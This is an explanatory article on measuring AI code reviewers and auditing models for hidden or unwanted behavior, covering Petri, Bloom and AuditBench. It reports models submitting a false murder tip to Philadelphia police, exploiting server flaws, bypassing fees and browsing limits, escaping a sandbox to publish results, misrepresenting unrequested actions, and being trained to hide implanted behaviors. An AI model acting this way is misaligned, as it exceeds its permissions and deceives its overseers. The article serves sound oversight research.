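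OpenAI reports that, in everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed changes) written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. By October 2025, the system was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

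These rates suggest that about half of the comments were worth acting on, but they don't measure recall, so a reviewer that missed most bugs could have the same rates. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes have needed bug fixes later, which is more relevant to missed bugs, but they don't say how many fewer.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. The automatic checks used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less because no developer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both purposes, since a model trained with an oversensitive checker may become too cautious.

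### When extra context gets in the way

Giving a reviewer more text doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on pull requests that people had already reviewed. Given only the diff, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised. All eight did better with a short prompt containing the diff and a summary than with a slightly longer one that added details about tests and how the code runs. *AACR-Bench* (2026) likewise identifies irrelevant retrieved code as a significant cause of wrong review comments. When GitHub gave Copilot better tools for exploring code, its reviews got worse at first.

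This probably conflicts less with OpenAI's result than it seems to, because Kumar's models received a fixed set of information, while OpenAI's reviewer could open a file or run a program to resolve a specific doubt.

In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that limits both how much it reads and how much it reports. A separate agent reviews each changed file. It can search the whole repository, but each search returns at most 100 matches and each file read returns at most 500 lines. A model given only the diff then deletes any comment the diff contradicts. The table compares this system with the review command in Anthropic's Claude Code on 200 pull requests, for which experts had verified 1,505 comments. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6.

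| | Claude Code | OpenCodeReview |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 5,980 | 889 |
| Expert comments matched | 435 | 301 |
| Recall | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| Precision | 7.2% | 33.9% |
| Tokens used per pull request | 5.7 million | 0.4 million |

Claude Code matched 134 more of the experts' comments, but it posted almost 5,000 more comments that matched none of theirs, or 37 for each extra match. Some of those may have been correct, because the experts may not have listed every fault. The two systems differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the other system's higher precision came from deleting comments.

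### What CR-Bench measures

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, start from bugs in SWE-bench Verified and trace each one back to the pull request that introduced it. The reviewer sees that earlier pull request and has to spot the bug. An AI judge then classifies every comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. With $H$ hits, $G$ valid suggestions, $N$ noise comments and $B$ known bugs, the measures are

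$$\text{recall} = \frac{H}{B}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{H}{H+G+N},$$

$$\text{usefulness rate} = \frac{H+G}{H+G+N}, \qquad \text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{H+G}{N}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is the usefulness rate on a different scale, so a usefulness rate of 80% always means a ratio of 4.

Precision is low for every agent on this benchmark, partly because each pull request has only one known bug. An agent that posts eight comments on each pull request can't exceed 12.5% precision if only one of them can count as a hit, even when the other seven describe real faults.

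The March 2026 study compared agents that reviewed the diff once with agents that also criticized their own review and looked for bugs they had missed.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Usefulness rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, self-criticism | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
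| GPT-5-mini, self-criticism | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

With self-criticism, the models found more bugs but also posted more noise. Given 174 known bugs, the rates imply that GPT-5-mini's total rose from about 910 comments to 1,500, with about 35 more noise comments for each extra bug it found. GPT-5.2's total fell from about 1,320 to 1,120, but it still posted about 16 more noise comments for each extra bug. The total number of comments is therefore a poor guide to how much noise a developer has to read.

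The same team's November follow-up, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), reversed the finding about noise. It tested four models with three AI judges, and self-criticism raised both recall and usefulness for every model. GPT-5.2's recall rose from 28.9% to 33.0%, and its usefulness rate from 86.2% to 89.8%. The trade-off between recall and noise is therefore not inevitable, and self-criticism may not cause it.

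But the usefulness rate depends heavily on the judge. For the same comments from GPT-5-mini with self-criticism, the rate was 97.5% with one judge and 41.7% with another. Under the main instructions, judges were to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, which leaves a lot to interpretation. Human experts also disagreed. When three developers classified 60 comments, agreement between any two ranged from 48% to 75%. Recall varied much less between judges. Comparisons by the same judge are more reliable than absolute scores.

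A reviewer can also write mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. On average, the judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best agents found about a third. None of the other agents could run code or open additional files, so their results don't show how well a reviewer like OpenAI's would do.

### Pricing a missed bug

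Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 changes to the chest-pain assistant's software, which contain 20 bugs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 140 | 16 |
| Bugs found | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong comments | 126 | 6 |
| Recall | 70% | 50% |
| Precision | 10% | 63% |

Reviewer A finds four more bugs and makes 120 more wrong comments, or 30 for each extra bug. If each wrong comment takes up 20 minutes of developers' time (10 to check it and 10 lost to the distraction), each extra bug takes up 10 hours. Ten hours is reasonable for catching a bug that shows the wrong emergency number but far too long for a misaligned button. At 20 minutes per wrong comment, the March figures from CR-Bench would mean about 5 hours per extra bug with GPT-5.2 and 12 with GPT-5-mini.

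This calculation assumes that developers read every comment with equal care. If they get tired of Reviewer A and ignore three in ten of its comments at random, they will learn of 9.8 bugs on average, fewer than the 10 that Reviewer B finds. OpenAI prefers precision because of this kind of loss, which benchmarks don't measure.

### What AI reviewers missed in instruction files

A reviewer can read the whole repository and still not report what people care about. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which tell a coding agent how to behave in a project. No test can show that such an instruction is true or necessary, so review is the main safeguard. Yet in 71.9% of 2,870 pull requests that changed these files, nobody gave the change a substantive review.

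The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised in 446 of the pull requests and checked that the concerns were well founded. They then gave three AI reviewers access to the full repository and ran them on the same changes. A concern counted as found only if the AI review raised the same point in the same direction. The table shows the totals and some of the categories.

| Concern | Raised by people | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
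|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The content has no practical value | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A command or link doesn't work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The file refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All concerns | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

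Together the three found 6.9%. In one case, a human reviewer objected that a file described a directory that didn't exist, while OpenCode's review praised the same file for its correct folder structure.

The concerns that all three AI reviewers missed were not trivial. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of them, compared with 55% of the concerns that at least one AI reviewer found. The 71% partly reflects the method, because the researchers used an author's response as one sign that a concern was valid.

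The benchmark gives no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised, so its results show that AI and human reviews overlap little, but not that the AI reviews lack value. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary code. ChatGPT matched only 10% of 447 human comments, a gap that the study found was not explained by a lack of context, but it also found real problems that people had missed.

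A reporting threshold could explain part of the result for instruction files. Yang and colleagues used each product's standard review command, and a reviewer built to report serious bugs may not report a pointless rule. Almost a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't address the instructions. Running the test again with the human concerns listed in the prompt would help to separate problems the reviewers can't detect from those they detect but don't report.

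### Directing reviewers to stated concerns

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analyzed 2,590 survey responses. Of the respondents, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 42% said they saw comments about trivial issues at least half the time. Changing the number of comments can't fix both problems, because a reviewer that reports more will usually add trivial comments too. Many developers already tell AI reviewers what to look for.

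In the survey, 47% of respondents named specific concerns for the AI to review, and 55% gave it instructions written for their project or team. One engineering manager chose areas such as security or performance based on what each author had tended to get wrong. The share using several passes or several agents was also 55%, although some interviewees noticed that these found the same issues.

People narrowed their own reviews too. Of those asked, 57% prioritized certain parts of a change, 38% held back comments on minor issues, and 71% said their reviews had shifted toward matters such as design and intent. The most popular remedy was to have authors or AI tools review a change before a colleague sees it, which removes simple mistakes early.

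These are the opinions of developers at one company, and the study didn't measure whether the strategies caught more bugs. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes, but this may be because the developers with the most to review were more likely to use it.

Teams can tell Codex what to look for in reviews by listing their concerns in a file called AGENTS.md. One example in OpenAI's documentation is verifying that a login check protects every route into a program. A team can add stricter rules for a sensitive part of the code, or ask for a single review that looks only for security problems. But changes to AGENTS.md rarely get a proper review, so a careless edit could remove a concern from every later review without anyone noticing.

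### Rare but serious faults

A reviewer tuned for precision may suppress an uncertain warning about a disaster. Developers never see the warning, so suppressing it doesn't lower the share of comments they act on, and may even raise it. In the talk, Trębacz acknowledged the risk of favoring what OpenAI can measure over the worst cases.

The threshold for reporting a possible bug should depend on its severity. Assume again that a comment takes 10 minutes to check and wastes another 10 minutes if it is wrong. Under the formula, a bug that would waste three hours is worth reporting when the probability that it is real exceeds 11%. For a bug that would waste 100 hours, the threshold is 0.3%. A possible bug with a 5% chance of being real is therefore worth reporting if it would waste 100 hours but not if it would waste three. A rule that every comment must be at least 50% likely to be right would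 keep both from being reported.

Codex uses a simpler severity filter. On GitHub, it flags only issues rated priority P0 or P1, which limits comments to what OpenAI calls "high-priority risks". Teams can change which issues qualify, for example by telling Codex to treat missing tests as P1.

This works only if the reviewer recognizes how serious a fault is. It might classify a wrong emergency number as a minor translation issue and never report it. No threshold can help with a bug the reviewer didn't find. In the November study by Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with self-criticism caught only 45.8% of high-severity bugs and 27.0% of medium-severity ones.

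Very low thresholds bring back the noise. At 0.3%, a reviewer could raise about 300 false alarms for each real bug, and each false alarm would do more damage as developers lost patience. Low thresholds therefore suit a short list of named faults. For the chest-pain assistant, the team could ask the reviewer to report every plausible doubt about the emergency number or the advice to call it, and set a much higher bar for everything else. The reviewer should also save the findings it doesn't post, so that an engineer can check a random sample to see whether the threshold is filtering out anything serious.

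## Auditing a model for unwanted behavior

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted tendencies in a whole AI model. A team worried about wrong emergency numbers can tell its code reviewer to look for them, but an auditor often doesn't know in advance what fault to look for. The advice to check only relevant behavior therefore doesn't help much at the start of an audit.

Suppose the chest-pain assistant gives good advice to nearly everyone but tells people to wait if they say they can't afford an ambulance. Such an answer would fail a rubric with a criterion on emergency care, but test questions that never mention money wouldn't produce one. An auditor would have to try many kinds of conversation, notice the dangerous answer among hundreds of good ones, and work out that the remark about money had caused it.

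### Exploring many scenarios with Petri

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this kind of search, in October 2025. A researcher writes seed instructions, each a plain-language description of a situation to try. For each seed, an AI model called the auditor plans and holds a conversation with the target, the model being audited. The auditor plays the user, sets the target's standing instructions, and invents tools and their results. If a conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores every transcript on several dimensions, such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, and researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

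Because the auditor adapts to the target's replies, a conversation can go somewhere the seed's author did not foresee, but the seeds still limit the search. Anthropic's pilot used 111 seeds on 14 models, which it considered too few to explore many possible edge cases. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Each model now goes through 181 seeds with two different auditors, and three judges score each of the 362 transcripts. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on older models, which misbehave more readily. If even those models behave well, the seed may not offer a real opportunity to misbehave.

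Petri's average scores are useful for comparing models, but they are not rates of misbehavior. They depend on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave in a particular way, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. For example, if a model averages 0.04 for flattery over 111 seeds, and someone adds 70 seeds that give it no chance to flatter, the average falls to about 0.025 even though the model hasn't changed.

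A single transcript can be more informative than an average score. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, and when researchers read the transcripts, they found a pattern in which the model took an action nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when the user asked. The score alone would not have shown how the two behaviors were connected.

Good behavior in Petri is harder to interpret, because many capable models recognize tests and may behave better in them. Anthropic rewrote the seeds to be more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47%, but a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

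Making the scenarios more realistic also led several models to take fewer unrequested actions. Judging from the transcripts, some seem to have missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more ordinary material. If a model never opens the incriminating email, the test doesn't show whether it would handle the email well.

### Measuring one behavior with Bloom

Bloom starts from a behavior that the researcher has already chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

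1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the researcher's description of the behavior, along with any example transcripts, and works out how the behavior might appear and why it matters.
2. In the ideation stage, a model invents detailed scenarios that could bring the behavior out.
3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and simulates any tools, and continues until the target shows the behavior or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
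4. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and another model summarizes the whole set.

If $s_i$ is the score of conversation $i$ and there are $n$ conversations, Bloom's main measure is

$$\text{elicitation rate} = \frac{\text{number of conversations with } s_i \ge 7}{n}.$$

The average score adds information about severity, since two models can pass a score of 7 equally often while one shows milder forms of the behavior much more often. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors in 16 models, including self-preservation and a bias toward options connected with the model itself. They used three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, and the project took a few days.

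One test checked whether Bloom measures what it should. It compared a Claude model instructed to behave in one of ten odd ways with the same model without the instructions. Neither the model that played the user nor the judge had access to the instructions. Bloom clearly distinguished the two versions for every behavior except self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Bloom had therefore not missed the behavior, but a comparison with a baseline can't reveal a fault that the baseline shares. The test was also fairly easy, because explicit instructions probably produce stronger tendencies than those a model picks up by accident in training.

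The researchers tested the judge separately on 40 transcripts that people had scored. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions using mistakes these two models made, which may have favored them over the nine other models. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale, which is reassuring because the measure depends on a threshold.

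A low elicitation rate can also mean that the model playing the user was bad at bringing out the behavior. One altered model was supposed to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did.

A large number of conversations can make a result look more precise than it is. Bloom can produce 50 conversations by inventing ten scenarios and writing four variations of each. If results within each group of five correlate at 0.5, then by the formula for correlated judges, the 50 conversations provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones. Adding more variations of the same ten scenarios will not show how the target behaves in other scenarios.

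Bloom's scenarios are designed to provoke the behavior, so the elicitation rate is not the share of real users who would encounter it. To estimate that share, an overseer also has to know how often similar situations arise in real use. If the chest-pain assistant advises waiting in 15% of test conversations that mention cost, and 4% of real conversations about chest pain mention cost, then about 6 in 1,000 real conversations about chest pain would contain the dangerous advice. This estimate assumes that the simulated users write much like real ones.

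### From a discovery to a measurement

Petri can find behaviors nobody thought to look for, but it can't measure how common they are. Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest following it with Bloom, which can estimate how common a behavior is in a chosen set of situations once someone has named the behavior.

The second tool also protects against false alarms from a wide search. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts for deception, it will flag three or four of the 362 Petri collects per model, and it can make the same error on every other dimension. Researchers who rerun the flagged scenarios may not see the behavior again. New conversations about the suspected behavior give a fairer estimate, because nobody selected them for their alarming results.

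After finding an unwanted behavior and before measuring it, auditors usually need to ask what causes it. In the pilot, Anthropic noticed that several models tried to report wrongdoing by their fictional employers to outsiders. A model often sees only part of the situation and could leak private information by mistake, even though reporting wrongdoing might seem admirable. The researchers tested seven models, removing one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the instruction to act independently generally lowered scores for this behavior the most. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Scores also fell when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

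In other versions, the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, and some models still tried to report it. This suggests that they were partly responding to the story's structure rather than to any harm. The initial search could not have distinguished between these explanations because its scenarios combined all the elements.

### AuditBench: finding behaviors that someone has hidden

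When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building 56 models with known faults. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers used two methods to implant each behavior and two to train the model not to admit it, which gives four models per behavior. All 56 start from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta.

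An unwanted behavior was implanted in some models by training them on conversations that display it, and in others by training them on artificial documents that describe it. Before they were trained to deny the behavior, the models trained on conversations admitted to it in about 9% of answers to direct questions, and those trained on documents in about 51%. After the more effective of the two methods of denial training, the rates were about 1% and 2%, so asking these models what is wrong with them is almost useless.

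The investigator was an AI agent that could always talk to the target and write the target's standing instructions. Depending on the configuration, it also had other tools. It logged its observations and kept a list of suspected behaviors, which it cut to at most ten at the end. A run succeeded if any behavior on the final list matched the hidden one. Running each of the 13 tool configurations 16 times on each model gave 11,648 audits.

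With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in about 37% of runs, but its success varied widely by behavior. It reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appear in nearly every answer. It often failed on behaviors that appear only in certain contexts, because it never saw them. For models trained on documents that made them oppose AI regulation, its success rate was 0% in some configurations. Repeating the same audit many more times would be unlikely to help in those cases.

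The most effective tools made the search more varied. Another model wrote many different prompts, the tool ran the target on all of them, and the investigator received all the prompts and replies. Two tools of this kind each raised average success above 50%. One had the target write messages a user might send, and the other had it continue text without the usual chat format.

An auditor can find scenarios that no person has thought of by having the target model write the user's messages. One target gave only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator could talk to it for days without thinking to claim to work at Anthropic. But the model had been trained on conversations with Anthropic staff, so when the auditing tool prompted it for typical user messages, some began by introducing the user as an Anthropic researcher. Sending those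 messages back to the model triggered the behavior.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity had mixed results. The best was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's internal activity. In one of the four training setups, it beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors. For opposition to AI regulation, the success rate rose from 0% to 88%. On other behaviors, though, the oracle's answers were too general or too noisy to help much.

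These percentages don't apply directly to faults that arise by accident. Models trained on documents were much easier to audit than those trained on conversations, and the method used to train models to deny their behavior also made a large difference. Nobody knows which setup, if any, resembles a natural fault. The success rate also doesn't account for false alarms, because every model in the test had a hidden behavior and the investigator succeeded if one of its ten suspicions was right. An overseer who ran the same investigator on an unfamiliar model could receive ten plausible suspicions without knowing whether any was true.

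### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. They applied it to the target and asked a judge whether the output contained information that would identify the hidden behavior. Some tools did well on this test but hardly improved the investigator's success. This makes sense because the judge could compare the output with a known behavior, while the investigator had to work out what it was.

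Sometimes the investigator didn't use a good tool enough. It often called such a tool five to ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation. That is too few calls to cover many kinds of situations. Tools that generate prompts in bulk reduce this problem because a single call returns many replies.

The investigator also had difficulty separating useful evidence from misleading or irrelevant results. One tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model sometimes appeared misaligned when it wasn't, so the investigator followed false leads. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable topics. For the model that opposed AI regulation, the list of active features included some on AI governance and regulatory frameworks. That clue is obvious in hindsight, but the investigator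 had to pick it out from many other features.

This is so hard at the start of an audit because most of the possible explanations are false. Suppose the investigator has 20 possible explanations, of which one is true. A tool points to the true one 80% of the time and to each false one 10% of the time, so its informedness is 0.70. On average, it produces 0.8 true leads and 1.9 false ones, so only about 30% of its leads are right. If the investigator then checks each lead with a second, independent test that has the same error rates, 77% of the leads that pass are right. A wide search therefore needs narrow follow-up even when its tools are good, and adding another noisy tool to the search may only add more leads.

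The investigator sometimes saw the hidden behavior but took it for an ordinary quirk. For example, a model's praise for a researcher's plan may just be politeness. To recognize the hidden rule, the investigator has to compare that praise with the model's replies to other people who present the same plan.

A judge that reads the target's reasoning may also adopt its mistakes. After Claude models broke into real systems during exercises, Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught them. The monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had argued repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that there was no real harm. Giving that monitor more of the model's reasoning might have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

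### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes failures that occurred during tests meant for other purposes. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens and fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid a browsing tool's limits.

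The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up sighting in a real case. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

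Anthropic found the false tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police could not have warned the company earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they learned of the tip only from Anthropic and then found it in their records, marked as spam.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that an internal review found the case. The most specific account of that review comes from a small news site, Novaknown. Its *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says the review reread old test transcripts, starting in July with cybersecurity tests and ending with lower-risk ones, including the random web pages. The start date fits Anthropic's statement that it began reviewing cybersecurity transcripts on July 23, five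 days after the false tip. If Novaknown is right, a broad review of old records found the case, but only when it reached a category that had seemed unimportant.

Anthropic's more specific checks were unlikely to find the tip. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that stops a model if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, but Haiku 4.5 was supposed to have internet access. Anthropic had also searched recent tests of unreleased models for escapes, but Haiku 4.5 had already been released and had not escaped.

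Even the search through 481 million transcripts did not rule out less serious cases. On September 9, Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing else as serious as the break-ins, and it discovered the false tip 19 days later.

Starting with the cybersecurity tests was reasonable, since a break-in can do much more harm than a submitted form. But a review ordered by expected risk reaches the least expected failures last, and similar failures can continue in the meantime. Novaknown relays a report that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete applications through a US visa form, 19 of them in August. Reading a few transcripts from every kind of test at the start might have revealed sooner that models were submitting forms, although it could easily have missed the police tip.

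Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests. The Straits Times reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This will require test cases that resemble the known failures and others that don't, because a monitor that catches false murder tips may miss a false insurance claim.

### The order of work

An audit can start with exploration, using varied seeds, messages written by the target model, and records of real use. For the chest-pain assistant, the auditor would vary who is asking, what they can afford, what they want to hear, and what came earlier in the conversation. Someone should read the strangest transcripts as well as the worst-scoring ones, since the judge can only score the dimensions listed in its instructions.

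When a model behaves oddly, the auditor writes down a testable explanation. "The assistant is sometimes careless" is too vague to test, whereas "the assistant recommends waiting when a person mentions the cost of an ambulance" predicts which conversations will go wrong. Similar actions may need different explanations. In the Philadelphia case, nothing in the instructions ruled out submitting a form. In a related test that Novaknown describes, Claude was told to stop before the last step but submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. A clearer rule might prevent only the first mistake.

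A narrow test changes the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. The auditor might send the assistant 200 pairs of messages that differ only in a remark about cost. If the assistant advises waiting in reply to 30 of the messages with the remark and 1 of those without it, the mention of cost is very likely part of the reason it gives that advice.

Such a test can also show that a convincing explanation is wrong. In July, Anthropic thought that its models had attacked real systems because the models believed the systems were simulated. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that it should not have relied so heavily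 on the model's stated beliefs.

Once the cause is reasonably clear, a tool like Bloom can measure how often the behavior occurs and how severe it is. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, versus roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

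The auditor then returns to exploration, using the confirmed behavior to choose new places to look. If a remark about cost makes the assistant advise waiting, a remark about childcare or a missed day of work might too. But some of the new search should be unrelated to the last discovery, or the audit will gradually become a study of one fault. The auditor should also repeat the search after any retraining meant to fix the fault, because the training may have changed other behavior.

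Finding nothing has a different meaning at each stage.

| Stage | What a clean result shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The auditor and judge found no problem in the situations they tried | That other situations are safe, or that the target noticed its opportunities to misbehave |
| Forming a hypothesis | No explanation fits the odd transcripts so far | That the odd answers were accidents |
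| Narrow test | Changing the suspected cause made no detectable difference in these cases | That the behavior has gone away, since its cause may be something else |
| Measurement | The behavior is uncommon in these scenarios, with this auditor and judge | That it is uncommon in real use, or that the model has no other faults |
| Renewed exploration | The wider search found no further problem of the kinds it could recognize | That unread records are clean, or that the judge would recognize an unfamiliar failure |

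An auditor can make a clean result more convincing by running the same procedure on a model with a known fault of the same kind. For the chest-pain assistant, that could be a copy with secret instructions to recommend waiting whenever someone mentions money. If the audit misses the fault in the copy, then finding no fault in the real assistant is only weak evidence that it has none.

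## Choosing what to check without missing hidden failures

A full audit takes days, and the overseers of a widely used assistant can't run one before every decision. In the hours they have, they need to look for both the failures they already fear and ones nobody has thought of.

1. Start from the decision, such as whether to release a new version.
2. List the ways it could go wrong, including bad conduct that would still leave a good result.
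3. Put each existing check next to the failures it could reveal, and mark the failures that have no check.
4. Direct costly checks, such as a physician's time, to failures that are likely and harmful.
5. Take a random sample of everything else.
6. Estimate how many failures the checks missed.
7. Revise the list and start again.

### Mapping checks to failures

For the release of a new chest-pain assistant, the list might begin like this.

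| Way to fail | Existing check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a person in danger to wait | Rubric criterion that rejects the answer | Situations that no test question describes |
| Gives a wrong emergency number | Comparison of the table with an official list | A number the assistant recalls without using the table |
| Sends a health record to a stranger | Review before the record leaves | A harmful request that looks routine |
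| Buries the instruction under other advice | Weighted criterion on the opening | Little, and the harm is smaller |
| Fails in a way nobody has listed | None | Everything |

An overseer can rank the rows by multiplying the probability of each failure by the harm it would do and the chance that the check would catch it, then dividing by the resources the check takes. By this measure, a failure a tenth as likely as another deserves the same attention if it does ten times the harm. The probabilities will mostly be guesses, which is one reason to keep a random sample.

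Engineers who verify computer chips and self-driving cars use a method called coverage-driven verification to find gaps in such a list. They can't test a car in every situation, so they name the dimensions that matter, such as the maneuver, the traffic and the weather, and divide each into a few values. Every combination of values is a bucket. A program generates random scenarios, records which bucket each one falls into and checks the outcome. The engineers then aim more tests at buckets that are empty or produce failures.

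For the chest-pain assistant, the dimensions could be five sets of symptoms, four reasons for not going to hospital, three kinds of person asking, and three points in the conversation. That makes 180 buckets. If one of the four reasons is the cost of an ambulance, a test set with no conversations about money leaves 45 buckets empty, however large it is. When grading each conversation takes a lot of work, 20 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values from different dimensions at least once.

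An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 has become an argument for this method. The company had given an internal model a contest task of training a small language model as fast as possible, and told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, and published the results.

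OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, cover this case. An explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks instructions in the task material, and a model that is unsure should ask before doing something with serious or irreversible consequences. A verification engineer counted the prompts that test these rules in OpenAI's public evaluation suite. There were 47 for the general clause on whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause on when a user implicitly gives authority to a tool's output, the four clauses on side effects, or the two on asking before an irreversible action.

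OpenAI says it measures agents' behavior with internal evaluations, so it may have tested those clauses privately. But the public prompts include many cases where the rule is easy to apply and none where instructions conflict, which a total count of prompts wouldn't show.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying the environments where the model had misbehaved. Engineers who use coverage maps would also vary where the conflicting instruction comes from, whether the action can be undone and how late in the task the conflict arises. This approach seems right, but the argument for it is an analogy from testing chips and cars, and no experiment on AI models supports it. A map includes only the dimensions somebody thought of, and its proponents accept that it doesn't deal with a model that deliberately looks for gaps in the testing. Marking a combination of conditions as covered shows only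 that a test ran, which is little use if the judge wouldn't have noticed a failure.

### Reading 1,000 records out of 100,000

Suppose a company has 100,000 records of conversations, 50 of them harmful, and a reviewer with time to read about 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the reviewer recognizes every harmful record they read. If they pick 1,000 at random, they find 0.5 harmful records on average, and their chance of finding any is

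$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

A program that uses little compute could screen all the records first. If it catches 90% of the harmful records and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 45 of the 50 harmful records and about 1,000 of the 99,950 harmless ones. The reviewer then reads these 1,045 records and finds 45 harmful ones, 90 times as many as before for almost the same effort. More than 95% of the program's flags are false alarms, so it would be far too inaccurate to use on its own, but it works well for choosing which records the reviewer should read.

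The false-alarm rate largely determines how well this works. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents an open classifier for reviewing conversation logs, which scores requests and responses for 14 kinds of harm without generating text. With false alarms limited to 5% of safe items on its makers' benchmark, it caught 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests. At the rates for responses, it would flag about 47 of the 50 harmful records in the example, along with about 5,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who read a random 1,000 of the flagged records would find about nine harmful ones.

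Reading the highest-scoring records first should do better if the scores rank the records usefully. General reasoning models did much worse under the 5% limit because their probabilities clustered near 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold.

### Finding the conversations worth reading

OpenAI has a method for this problem called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable conversations for safety evaluation. An embedding is a list of numbers $x$ that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A logistic classifier turns the list into a probability with a single weighted sum:

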